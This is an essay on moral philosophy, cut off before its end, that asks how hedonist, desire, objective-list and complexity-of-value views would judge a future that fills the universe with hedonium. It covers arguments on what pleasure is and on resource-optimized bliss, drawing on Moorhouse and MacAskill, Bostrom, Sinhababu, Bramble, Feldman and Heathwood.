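# Optimized-pleasure futures judged by hedonist, desire, objective-list and complexity-of-value views

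## What an optimized-pleasure future is and which theories judge it

An optimized-pleasure future is one in which a technologically mature civilization has turned most of the resources it can reach into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Some theories of what makes a life go well imply that a civilization could do nothing better with its resources, while others imply that it would be wasting nearly all of them.

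In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) put the number of galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could affect at 20 billion. In an optimized-pleasure future, machines might spread through those galaxies, break up the planets for raw material and build computers from it. Each computer would be the size of a sugar cube and run one short experience of bliss over and over. Whatever had the experience would have no memory of the last one, no sight, no language and no plans, because each of these would use energy that could produce more bliss. There would be no pain, but also no people, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently.

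The usual alternative is the varied future, in which the same resources support many different rich and happy lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar society, which they call "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to live as they like and choose among many cultures, while science advances and wild nature recovers. Their utopia stays close to Earth, so the varied future is that kind of society repeated, with endless differences, across all the galaxies. It is important to keep the two futures equal in size, because comparing a universe of hedonium with one good galaxy would mostly test our attitude to size. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value possible.

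### Hedonium and utilitronium

According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" in a 2012 essay, "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?" In a reply to the essay, Knutsson (2017) explains that Shulman meant computing hardware optimized for the most pleasure per unit of energy, and compared it with "dolorium", hardware optimized for the most pain. By default, Shulman expected hedonium to produce as many units of pleasure per joule as dolorium would produce units of pain.

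Knutsson points out that the optimum concerns the total amount of pleasure, not its intensity. The largest total might come from intense pleasures or from a great many mild ones, so the intense bliss in most pictures of hedonium is a guess. He also doubts that anyone knows what a unit of pleasure is. No one could say whether fear or pride takes less energy to produce without a unit of each, and Knutsson thinks that pleasure and pain may be in the same position. The definition of hedonium requires less than Shulman's comparison did because it doesn't compare pleasure with pain, but it still requires that pleasures can be added together.

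Nick Bostrom took up the word in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. *Hedonium*, a page of collected quotations, reproduces the passage. Bostrom imagines an AI with hedonism as its final goal. It builds "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and runs digital minds on it in states of euphoria. To save resources, it leaves out memory, perception and language, and simulates the rest coarsely. It replaces repeated computations with a lookup table, or lets many minds share most of their machinery. Bostrom also warned that an AI with the wrong criterion for pleasure might, in saving resources this way, remove whatever made the minds conscious and fill the universe with unconscious machinery. Such machinery would not be hedonium, which by definition feels good.

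People had this ambition before the word existed. In 1881 the economist F. Y. Edgeworth, quoted on the same page, compared souls to particles in a mechanical system. The particles' movements obey one maximum principle, and he suggested that the souls' movements might continually realize "the maximum energy of pleasure".

Some writers use "utilitronium" as a synonym for hedonium. In a broader sense, utilitronium is matter arranged to hold as much as possible of whatever a utilitarian considers ultimately valuable. For a utilitarian who cares about satisfied preferences, it would contain as much satisfied preference as possible, and it might feel very little. The entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, describes hedonium as the hedonistic utilitarian's version of utilitronium. It also gives the name "orgasmium" and describes the material as homogeneous. Uniformity is better treated as a likely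 result of optimizing than as part of the definition, because if one arrangement yields the most pleasure per unit of resources, a builder who wants the most pleasure has a reason to copy it everywhere.

### Three theories of well-being

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry uses "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is good only as a means, such as money. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being as Parfit did in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

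Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good for someone in itself, and only displeasure is bad. The handbook chapter *Hedonism* (2015) defines it as the claim that "all and only positive experiences are good for you". "All" includes the pleasure of scratching an itch as well as the pleasure of finishing a novel, while "only" means that the finished novel benefits its author only through the good experiences it brings.

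Desire theory is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. A desire is satisfied when the thing wanted happens, whether or not the person finds out. Parfit's example is a strong wish not to be deceived. If a man has that wish and his friends deceive him without his noticing, his life is worse according to desire theory, even though it feels exactly as it would have with honest friends. Parfit thinks the theory should count only desires about one's own life. Otherwise, a person who met a sick stranger and hoped for a cure would become better off when the stranger recovered, years later and far away.

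Objective-list theory is the view that several things are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, moral goodness, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. Such lists usually include pleasure too. Pummer (2017) observes that most pluralists, who think several kinds of thing are good for us, accept that pleasure is one of them. They reject the hedonist's claim that it is the only one.

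Parfit imagines living for fifty years, during which he is very happy, achieves great things, does much good, and loves and is loved by many people. He says this life would go extremely well on any theory, though the theories explain why differently. Hedonists count the happiness. Desire theorists count the love and the achievements, assuming he wanted them, and objective-list theorists count them whether or not he did. Parfit uses deceit to show how deep this difference goes. Desire theorists say that being deceived is bad for us because we do not want it, while objective-list theorists say that we do not want it because it is bad for us.

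Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why this sort of agreement is normal. Most of the help people can give one another consists of useful means, such as health, education or money. A child who recovers from an illness feels better, gets what she wanted, and can go back to her friends and her lessons. The goods on objective lists also tend to improve people's experience, so a policy that promotes one theory's good promotes the others' as well. They add that the surviving theories are the ones that fit our intuitions about familiar cases, and they compare these theories to curves drawn through the same few points. Many different curves fit those points but diverge widely outside their range.

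Engineers who could design minds could make beings outside the range of ordinary experience. One such being might always be in bliss but have no knowledge or friends, roughly what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "happiness machine". Another might get everything it wants and feel almost nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) come close to this second case in *AI Wellbeing*, where they apply hedonist, desire and objective-list theories to AI agents built around language models. They argue that such agents could have desires, and with them well-being, without being conscious. The three theories have different implications for beings like these, and ordinary experience is a poor guide to which theory is right because the theories coincide there. An Introduction to Utilitarianism's *Theories of well-being* (2023) suggests that whether our descendants inherit a utopia or a dystopia may depend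 on which theory is correct.

### From a good life to a good world

All three are theories of what is good for a subject, which is a separate question from what makes a world good. To conclude that an optimized-pleasure future is best, a hedonist also needs welfarism, the view that well-being is the only value, and a rule for combining the well-being of many subjects into the value of a world.

The total view supplies such a rule: the best world has the greatest sum of well-being. If subjects 1 to *n* have lifetime well-being *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the value of their world is

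*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ.

On hedonism, each *w* is that subject's pleasure minus displeasure. Suppose a civilization has *R* units of resources, and the best possible use of one unit, called hedonium, yields *h* units of pleasure. The highest value the civilization can reach is then *h* × *R*, and it gets there only by putting every unit to that use. The sum is the same whether the pleasure belongs to a few long-lived subjects or to countless brief ones, and whether they differ or are all alike.

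A person can accept hedonism about well-being and reject one of the added premises. She might think that diversity makes a world better even when it makes nobody in it better off. Moorhouse and MacAskill include a lack of diversity among the ways a future could go wrong. If diversity of life matters morally, they say, a world of identical lives, each tuned for the greatest well-being, could miss almost all value. A hedonist can consistently say that every subject in that world is as well off as it could be and that the world is a poor one.

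Or she might replace the plain sum with a critical-level view, on which a life with well-being *w* adds *w* − *c* to the value of the world, where *c* is a fixed positive level. If *c* is 10 and each flash of bliss counts as a separate life with a well-being of 1, a trillion flashes contribute −9 trillion, and the world would have been better without them. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value on such a view. The result depends on how one counts subjects. If a single subject lived through all the flashes in one computer, its lifetime total could rise far above 10, and the same bliss would make the world better. On the total view, the value of the bliss is the same however it is divided among subjects.

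### What "nearly worthless" means

Calling an optimized-pleasure future nearly worthless means that it achieves only a small share of the value that the same resources could have produced. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this exact with a scale on which extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1. The "best feasible" future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The value of any other future *F* is the probability *p* at which getting *F* for certain is as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction.

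Someone who scores the optimized-pleasure future at 0.001 judges certain hedonium to be exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. She therefore prefers hedonium to extinction, which scores 0. A future worse than extinction would score below 0. Her ranking doesn't commit her to taking such gambles, since she may think it wrong to risk other people's lives even for a better prospect.

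The label can also apply to the varied future. If hedonium produces a thousand times as much pleasure per unit of resources as ordinary happy lives do, then on hedonism and the total view the varied future scores 0.001, even if its inhabitants are delighted.

Bostrom suggested turning every galaxy except the Milky Way into hedonium and keeping the Milky Way for humans. He argued that the result would be nearly as good "in fractional terms". Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so we should compare what could happen there with and without the exemption. On hedonism, the exemption might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings in place of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, a loss far greater than any wrong ever done on Earth. Haggstrom admits that he too would like to keep the Milky Way, but he argues that the small fraction does not make the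 sacrifice small, and on the total view he is right.

Someone who counts pleasure as one of several goods may still put the value of a universe full of it near zero, depending on how she combines those goods. Suppose she recognizes four, each scored from 0 to 1, and hedonium scores 1 for happiness and 0 for the rest. Averaging the scores gives hedonium 0.25, while multiplying them gives it 0. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of a future may well behave like a product. In their example, six factors average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021, because one of them is only 0.03. An objective-list theorist who wants to call hedonium nearly worthless therefore needs to explain either how the goods combine or why pleasure counts for so little beside the others.

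The fourth view, complexity of value, concerns human values in general and not only well-being. It is the claim that no one simple quantity, such as happiness, captures what humans value. According to the LessWrong entry, some people cite hedonium as evidence for this claim because they find a universe of it undesirable and infer that our ultimate values include more than happiness. The table gives the verdict each view leads to at first sight.

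| View | What counts | First verdict on the optimized-pleasure future |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism with the total view | The sum of pleasure minus displeasure | The best there is |
| Hedonism with a critical level, or with added value for diversity | Pleasure within each life, but more than a plain sum across lives | Possibly nearly worthless; worse than nothing if a critical level applies and the lives are brief |
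| Desire theory with the total view | Satisfied desires | No value if the hedonium wants nothing; perhaps a great deal if it wants its own bliss |
| Objective-list theory with the total view | Knowledge, achievement, friendship and other goods, usually including pleasure | Better than nothing; nearly worthless if the missing goods carry most of the value |
| Complexity of value | Many things that no single quantity can replace | Nearly worthless |

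## The hedonist case for filling the universe with bliss

Early utilitarians wrote for legislators, and few people since have thought it practical to base calculations on pleasure. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* suggests that, given mature technology, a classical utilitarian should perhaps try to convert the world into utilitronium, an implication the founders never had to face. For the foreseeable future, however, it says that even strict utilitarians should work for a milder bliss that varies in degree and still responds to what happens.

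The argument for the optimized-pleasure future has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and displeasure the only thing bad in itself.
2. The value of a world is the sum of the pleasure in it minus the displeasure, whoever feels it.
3. The resources a civilization can reach are limited.
4. Some arrangement of those resources yields more pleasure per unit than any other, and each repetition yields as much as the first.
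5. So the best future repeats that arrangement until the resources run out.

Premises 1 and 2 are moral. Premise 3 is empirical, and so is most of premise 4, though premise 4 also assumes that pleasure comes in units that can be added. The conclusion ranks futures but does not prescribe actions, so a person could accept it and still think it wrong to take apart an inhabited planet for raw material.

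Together, the premises make hedonium a kind of "utility monster", Robert Nozick's name for a being that gains far more from any sacrifice others make than they lose by it. Nozick thought such a being was an embarrassment for utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone else to it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* raises the possibility that some digital minds could be utility monsters.

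Premise 2 also implies that an empty galaxy is a loss, because bliss could have filled it. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* rejects this, arguing that the absence of happiness harms nobody if no existing being feels a need for it. A hedonist can answer that premise 2 compares the value of worlds. If pleasure is good, a world with more of it is better, even if the emptier world harms nobody.

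### Acquaintance with pleasure's goodness

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu agrees with most philosophers that hedonism is counterintuitive, so he argues from moral disagreement rather than from intuitions. At the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Although the poem is full of vengeance, none of its characters thinks these killings worth avenging. Sinhababu takes this and many similar cases as evidence that people have always disagreed about basic moral questions. When two people contradict each other on an objective matter, at least one of them is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error. He infers that our usual ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable, and that we should keep only those moral beliefs that come from an unusually reliable source.

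He knows of only one, phenomenal introspection, which means looking inward at what an experience is like. He argues that someone enjoying herself can tell that her experience is good, just as someone looking at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright. She can't inspect a stranger's pleasure, but if the stranger's experience is exactly like hers, it has the same intrinsic features, including goodness. This makes everyone's pleasure good, as the case for hedonium requires. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette defends a related view, that we can observe the goodness of pleasure in the experience itself.

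But a person who notices that pleasure feels good might learn that it is pleasant, that it is good for her, or that it makes the world better, and premise 1 needs the last of these. Sinhababu suggests that goodness and pleasure are the same property, as water and H₂O are the same substance, but he grants that this alone would not let anyone detect goodness by introspection. He therefore adds a theory of moral feelings, which he sketches but does not defend. Other hedonists take goodness to be something over and above the pleasure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that this gives them no advantage over anyone else who believes in non-natural moral properties, because direct acquaintance with an experience does not explain how we could know about a further property that is not part of the natural world.

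Introspective reports also conflict. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites a meditator, Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of intense bliss but still denies that pleasure exists as a positive. On this view, pleasure is at most freedom from disturbance, so no state is better than an undisturbed one. The sum in premise 2 could then never exceed zero, and an empty universe would be as good as one full of hedonium.

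Introspection may show that pleasure is good, but it does not show that nothing else is. Sinhababu gets the "only" in premise 1 from the argument about disagreement, and he admits that he cannot say precisely how much disagreement that argument needs. Even if that argument succeeds, it gives us reason only to doubt, not to deny, that knowledge or friendship is good in itself. Introspection does not support premise 2 either, because nobody can look inward at two people's pleasures and see that their values can be added together.

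### The experience requirement

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) starts from the experience requirement, the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only by changing what that being's experiences are like. Many people find this obvious, but he offers an argument for those who don't. If fame could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, it could benefit her after her death. But nothing can benefit the dead. So fame, success and satisfied desires benefit people only by affecting their experiences.

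To support the claim about the dead, Bramble points to artists such as Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson. Their lives were lonely, and they despaired because hardly anyone valued their work. After they died, they achieved the enormous success they had dearly wanted. If that success had been good for them, their lives would not have been so unfortunate after all, yet we still think they were. Bramble concedes that posthumous success might benefit people slightly, though he can think of no principled reason why the benefit should always be slight.

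A critic might accept the requirement that benefits affect experience but say that something else is needed too. Perhaps a writer benefits only if she has both the pleasure of fame and the fame itself. Bramble replies that she could then be made worse off by losing the fame without hearing of it, even though her experiences stayed the same. So the mixed view also violates the requirement.

The requirement does not by itself imply hedonism. Bramble assumes that if benefits consist in changes to experience, they consist in changes to pleasure and pain. Someone could instead hold that following a proof or hearing a fugue is a good experience partly for reasons other than its pleasantness. She would agree that nothing unfelt can benefit us but still prefer the varied future, because it is full of experiences that hedonium lacks. The requirement is therefore a stronger objection to the value of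 unfelt goods, such as a success that a person never hears about, than to the value of rich experience. Bramble also emphasizes diversity in a person's pleasures when he answers the usual objections to hedonism, so even a hedonist like him might not welcome one pleasure repeated forever.

Bramble also argues that the requirement commits hedonists to the felt-quality view of pleasure. If an attitude made an experience pleasant, a change of attitude could benefit someone without changing how anything felt. Critics of the felt-quality view say that sunbathing and cold beer feel nothing alike. Bramble answers that people are often wrong about their own experience, and borrows an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who can be angry about washing the dishes and sincerely fail to find the anger when he looks for it. This answer is in tension with Sinhababu's reliance on introspection.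 A hedonist can use both arguments only by claiming that we can reliably tell whether an experience feels good, but not what pleasures have in common. Even Schwitzgebel grants that we can tell when we are in serious pain, which gives Sinhababu some support for the first part of that claim.

### Why people might prize other things by mistake

If pleasure is the only good, hedonists need to explain why so many people value knowledge, friendship and achievement for their own sake. They can offer a debunking argument, which traces a belief to a cause that would have produced it whether or not it was true. Hedonists say that friendship and knowledge usually bring pleasure, so people come to want them for themselves and still want them in imagined cases without the pleasure.

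Some hedonists also ask us to imagine each supposed good in a world where nobody feels anything. True beliefs held by machines with no inner life seem worthless there, which suggests that the value of such goods comes from experience. But the thought experiment shows only that these goods need experience to be valuable. A friendship may be valuable only if the friends feel something, even if their feelings aren't all that matters in it.

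Hedonists have a stronger case about suffering. A universe of machines that torture everyone in them seems about as bad as a universe could be, and it hardly matters whether the victims are deceived or have no friends. If how the victims feel explains nearly everything bad about that universe, perhaps how its inhabitants feel explains everything good about the best one. This inference is sound only if good and bad are symmetrical, which a critic can deny while accepting the claim about torture.

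In their evolutionary debunking arguments, the philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce claim that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and would have done so whether or not the beliefs were true. This seems to threaten the belief that pleasure is good as much as any other moral belief. Sinhababu replies that this belief is a by-product of introspection. He argues that creatures that could not tell what they were experiencing would have misjudged their surroundings and died, so selection favored accurate introspection, which reveals that pleasure is good. The reply works only if being accurate about how pleasure feels also makes us accurate about its value. An animal that liked the taste of sugar would have eaten just as much of it without any view about whether the taste was good.

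### The most pleasure per unit of resources

The case for premise 4 begins with engineering. In the essay that introduced hedonium, Shulman considers computers efficient enough to emulate animal nervous systems on far less energy than the animals use. If the emulations felt what the animals feel, each unit of pleasure would take much less energy to produce. Leaving out the faculties that pleasure does not need, as Bostrom described, would reduce the energy needed further.

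Shulman also thinks that experiences could be far better than ours. In a passage that the Center for Reducing Suffering quotes, he suggests that orgasm may be less intense than the pain of a deadly injury because an animal loses much more reproductive success by dying than it gains from mating once. This limit on pleasure reflects what helped our ancestors reproduce, so a designer of minds would not have to keep it.

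Knutsson discusses a proposal that defines a unit of pleasure as the smallest difference in pleasure a subject can notice. Hardware that maximized such differences might contain an enormous number of them without seeming, to us, to be in especially great bliss, and we might feel that the high count was a kind of cheating. Knutsson also notes that Shulman's figures leave out the resources needed to create the hardware and its software, so an arrangement that takes few resources to run may still take many to create.

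In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a civilization that chose something other than the best arrangement would probably lose most of the value it could have had. They consider views on which value is linear in resources, so that each region of space and time contributes independently to the total. On such a view, some arrangement produces the most value per unit of resources, and a civilization reaches the best outcome by repeating that arrangement as many times as possible. They leave open whether the arrangement is a brief experience or a whole planet lasting for ages. Their argument applies to any good, and for hedonists that good is pleasure.

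They think that value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are enormously better than the rest. Suppose that out of 1,000 possible uses, 990 yield 1 unit of pleasure, nine yield 10 and one yields 1,000. A civilization that divided its resources equally among them would average 2.08 units, about 0.2 percent of the best use's yield. If the yields instead ranged from 80 to 120 and averaged 100, equal division would achieve 83 percent of the best.

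Moorhouse and MacAskill draw their evidence partly from ordinary life. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy that love brought him, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men exaggerated, but point out that the two had very similar brains and that other kinds of mind might feel much greater bliss. They also cite a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

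If the intensity of experiences follows a simple power law, that survey result implies an extremely fat tail. Under such a law, the chance that an experience exceeds intensity *x* falls in proportion to *x*^−α, and the chance that someone's top experience is at least twice as intense as the next is 2^−α. That chance exceeds one half only if α is below 1. However, people may not be able to judge such ratios accurately.

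Uncertainty strengthens the argument. If the best use is equally likely to be 1.2 times or 1,000 times as good as a typical one, its expected value is about 500 times that of a typical use. So a hedonist who is unsure how much better the best use is still has a strong reason to look for it.

### Many mild pleasures or a few intense ones

Knutsson left open whether intense or mild experiences would produce the most pleasure. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, argues that self-replicating robots working for a total hedonist would not fully optimize each planet they reached. Each further improvement to an experience takes more resources than the last, so the robots would produce more total pleasure by creating mediocre experiences in many places.

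Suppose bringing a planet to intensity *x* takes *x*² units of work, and the planet then produces *x* units of pleasure per century. Intensity 1 takes 1 unit of work and intensity 3 takes 9. With 9 units of work, the robots could bring one planet to intensity 3 and get 3 units of pleasure per century, or bring nine planets to intensity 1 and get 9.

Trammell adds that a finite time horizon generally pushes the robots back toward fuller optimization, because spreading out then has diminishing returns. Suppose everything in the example ends after ten centuries. The nearest planet can produce pleasure for all ten, the second for six, the third for three and the fourth for one, while the robots reach the others too late. Nine planets at level 1 now produce 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 20 units, while a single planet at level 3 produces 30. The best plan lies between these two.

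| Use of nine units of work | Pleasure per century with no deadline | Total pleasure by a ten-century deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Nine planets at level 1 | 9 | 20 |
| Nearest two at level 2, third at level 1 | 5 | 35 |
| Nearest planet at level 3 | 3 | 30 |

The example assumes that work is scarce and planets are plentiful. If the planets run out first, the robots can only raise the intensity on the ones they hold. Shulman argued on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), that colonists who care about welfare could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then divert resources to producing welfare. This would leave them almost as competitive as colonists who cared only about expansion. By the time they began producing welfare, their stock of matter would be fixed, and they would have to decide how best to use it.

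Premise 4 can still be true if the energy needed for pleasure rises faster than its intensity, but the evidence for a fat tail is then weaker. Russell's hours of joy show that some experiences are much more intense than others. If intense pleasure takes enough extra energy, a joyful hour could still yield less pleasure per unit of energy than a contented afternoon. But if his brain used about as much energy in those hours as in any others, the energy needed doesn't rise this way in brains like his. Nobody knows which pattern would hold for hardware designed to produce pleasure.

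### Whether people would want hedonium if they understood it

Some defenders of hedonium do not rely on objective moral facts. They claim that people already want hedonium without recognizing it, so an AI built to give people what they want should create it. They compare us to a man from a country where every banknote is worth one dollar. Shown two heaps of cash from across a room, he picks the bigger one, though the smaller one is made up of hundred-dollar bills. Size has always matched value in his experience, so he has trouble distinguishing size from value.

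Defenders of this view argue that we confuse being human with being able to feel, and variety with enjoyment. Five seconds on a beach followed by five at a waterfall may sound better than ten on the beach, but they say this is because we imagine a small increase in pleasure when the scene changes. If every moment in both cases feels equally good, we have already counted that increase and should be indifferent. They then ask us to compare a comfortable, ordinary life with an equally long one spent facing a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss. They predict that anyone who has cleared up the confusion will choose the wall, and argue that it should then make no difference whether a person or a machine feels the bliss.

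They also argue, more formally, that a complete description of the experiences in a world leaves out nothing that matters, so the world's desirability must be the sum of the desirability of its experiences. This does not follow, because a complete description of the experiences also shows whether they are all alike. Someone who wants variety can therefore rank worlds by their experiences alone and still deny that a world's desirability is that sum.

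In *Moral Anti-Realism*, a series of nine posts, Lukas Gloor (2022) objects to the confidence that everyone would come to agree, arguing that hedonists often generalize from their own intuitions. He separates two claims that "pleasure is good" can express. The first is that pleasure is unobjectionable in itself and that people often come to want it, which is so weak a claim that hardly anyone disputes it. The second is that we should all pursue pleasure with an optimizing mindset, so that more is always better and no state without pleasure is desirable in itself. This second claim covers how we should treat pleasure in every part of life. Gloor does not see how introspection could establish that, so hedonists who find it obvious may only be describing their own attitude to pleasure.

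Gloor offers his own case as a counterexample. If only his own life were at stake, he would choose a short, easy life over millions of happy years that he had to work hard to reach. He does work hard for other things, such as helping people and his personal relationships. He does not believe he experiences pleasure differently from hedonists, and he thinks many critics of hedonism are too careful for hedonists to dismiss as confused.

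This is a serious problem for the claim that everyone would endorse hedonium, since that claim is a prediction about people like Gloor. Its defenders can say he is still confused, but they need evidence of confusion other than his disagreement. It is less of a problem for Sinhababu, who argues that we should distrust widely shared moral reactions, including Gloor's. Gloor has a different reply to Sinhababu, who assumes that somebody is wrong in every moral disagreement. If there are no objective moral facts, two people can want different things without either being mistaken, so we can't infer error from disagreement.

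Gloor allows for hedonism as a personal commitment. A person may decide that she most wants to promote the happiness of others, and let that guide her where other people's goals don't settle what to do, including in decisions about which beings to create.

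## Whether bliss that is about nothing counts as pleasure

Hedonists who agree that pleasure is the only good can disagree about whether a universe of hedonium would contain any, because they disagree about what pleasure is. Some think it is a way of feeling, while others think it depends on an attitude, such as being glad about something or wanting the sensation one is having.

We can imagine a mind in a state that feels as wonderful as anything could. The mind has no thoughts and represents nothing, so it has nothing to be happy about. It also wants nothing, not even for the state to continue. Bostrom's AI might build stripped-down minds like this. We will call the state objectless bliss, using "bliss" only for how it feels and leaving open whether it is a pleasure.

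### Pleasure as a feeling

On the felt-quality view, a pleasure is an experience with a certain feel, whether or not it is about anything. Objectless bliss has that feel, so it is a pleasure, and a very great one. Rachels argues in *Hedonic Value* that pleasantness is intrinsic to an experience, so any perfect duplicate of it is equally pleasant. If a person could have a moment of this bliss during a rich life, the same moment in a computer the size of a sugar cube would be worth just as much.

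Philosophers describe the shared feel in different ways. Bramble (2011), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, holds that an experience is pleasant if and only if it contains one particular feeling. Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to volume, an aspect of every sound rather than a separate sound. Roger Crisp says enjoyable experiences all feel good in the way that experiences of red and blue are both experiences of color. Bramble objects that experiences of color are alike only in being visual, while pleasures can come through any sense or through the emotions.

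The choice between these versions would matter to someone building hedonium. Kagan compares pleasantness to loudness, which can't exist without a sound. If the comparison holds, the builder would need some other experience, perhaps warmth, and would turn up its pleasantness. If Bramble is right, the pleasant feeling might be able to occur alone, though nobody knows what that would be like.

The usual objection is that pleasures, such as those of sunbathing and drinking cold beer, feel too different to share any quality. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, looked for a common feeling in his own pleasures and found none. Fred Feldman writes in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert* that "there simply is no such feeling."

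Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, replies that all pleasures do have feeling good in common. Bramble thinks people miss this common feeling because it can be very faint and is scattered in tiny bits throughout an experience. Leonard Katz, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), adds that focused attention seems to compete with the experience of pleasure, so searching hard for the feeling may weaken it.

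These replies explain how people could overlook a feeling common to all pleasures, but they are not evidence that it exists. A defender of hedonium does not need such a feeling, however. If there are several pleasant feelings, someone building hedonium needs to produce only one of them. The felt-quality theorist would still have to say what makes them all pleasures.

### Feldman's attitudinal pleasure

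In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Feldman distinguishes sensory pleasure from attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased about something. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, gives the example that he is pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series, though he feels no pleasant sensations as he writes this. Feldman treats being pleased as an attitude like belief, which a person can take toward many states of affairs. On this view, all pleasures share this attitude, and they seem so different because their objects differ.

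Feldman then explains sensory pleasure in terms of the attitude. A sensation is a sensory pleasure if the person having it is pleased, at that moment, that it is occurring. The warmth of the sun on someone's skin is therefore a pleasure only if she is pleased about it, and the good lies in her being pleased. Katz explains in his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that the intensity of the attitude matters for Feldman, not that of any sensation.

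Feldman's character Stoicus wants only peace and quiet. He gets it, enjoys it, and dies happy, without ever feeling sensory pleasure or pain. A hedonist who counted only sensory pleasure would have to say Stoicus's life contained nothing good. Feldman can say it went well, because Stoicus was pleased with it throughout.

A mind in objectless bliss is the reverse of Stoicus, who is pleased about something but has no pleasant sensations. It feels wonderful but isn't pleased about anything. On Feldman's view, such a mind therefore has no pleasure, and a universe of such minds is worth no more than an empty one.

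The Stoicus case supports this verdict less than it first appears to. Stoicus gets exactly what he wants, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can use him as evidence for desire theory. But a felt-quality theorist can say that his contentment has a feel, although it is not a bodily sensation. Alastair Norcross allows for this reply in *Varieties of Hedonism in Feldman's Pleasure and the Good Life* (2007), where he suggests that a pleasure could have a feel that is not purely sensory. In *The Nature of Pleasure* (2007), Elinor Mason finds it implausible that pleasure need not feel like anything, and proposes that Feldman say the attitude itself has a feel.

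Katz raises another difficulty, taken from Elizabeth Anscombe. A woman who dislikes exercise may be pleased that she is exercising. Feldman's account seems to treat enjoying the exercise and being pleased that it is happening as the same attitude toward the same fact, yet she is pleased without enjoying it. If Anscombe is right, a builder who followed Feldman's account might produce minds that were pleased to be having a sensation they did not enjoy.

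### Heathwood's desire for the sensation

Heathwood's account of sensory pleasure starts from the idea that a sensation is pleasant when the person having it wants to be having it, which he then revises to handle counterexamples. Someone cleaning a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting because it means the alcohol is working, but the sting is still painful. So the desire must be intrinsic, meaning that the person wants the sensation for its own sake. An adult may long for the taste of a childhood cereal and then find it much too sweet, so the desire must exist at the same time as the sensation. And a person might wish he were smelling roses without realizing that he already is. To exclude this case, Heathwood requires the desire to be about that particular sensation, with which the person is directly acquainted, and not just about some sensation of its kind.

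The resulting definition is that a sensation *S*, occurring at time *t*, is a sensory pleasure at *t* if and only if its subject intrinsically desires at *t*, of *S* itself, that it be occurring at *t*.

"Desire" here means being in favor of something, or giving it a "mental thumbs up." Heathwood argues, against Aquinas, that people can want what they already have. His example is a man who hears that it is raining on his dirty car and says he wants the car right where it is. The desire also doesn't have to come before the sensation, since a pleasant smell can take someone by surprise. A hedonium mind could therefore do without memory or longing.

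The account has two advantages for anyone who wants to add up pleasure and subtract displeasure. It explains why they are opposites, since wanting a sensation is the opposite of wanting not to have it. This is harder to explain on a felt-quality view, because sensations can feel different without being opposites, as middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo do. The account also puts pleasure and displeasure on a common scale, the strength of a desire for or against a sensation.

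The drawback is that Heathwood reverses what most people would say about a massage. They would say they want the sensations because the sensations are pleasant, while he has to say the sensations are pleasant because they want them. He can say that someone books the massage because she expects to want the sensations when they come, but he accepts that, during the massage, her wanting them makes them pleasant.

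Objectless bliss includes no desire, so on this account it is not a sensory pleasure. The account also permits surprising kinds of hedonium. Feldman imagines a researcher who studies dizziness for so long that he comes to want it for its own sake, and suggests that the dizziness could still be unpleasant. Heathwood replies that if the researcher is attracted to the sensation itself, then he likes it, just as Heathwood likes a spicy curry that his mother finds painful. If Heathwood is right, a builder could choose whichever sensation is easiest to produce and attach a strong desire to it, and a universe filled with dizziness would be as good as one filled with any other sensation desired as strongly.

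Katz doubts that such a desire is enough. People can intensely want to keep scratching an itch, or can give in to an addictive craving, without enjoying it. Heathwood could reply that these desires are not for the sensation itself, but neuroscientists' evidence that liking and wanting can occur separately makes this reply harder to defend.

### Two minds that feel the same

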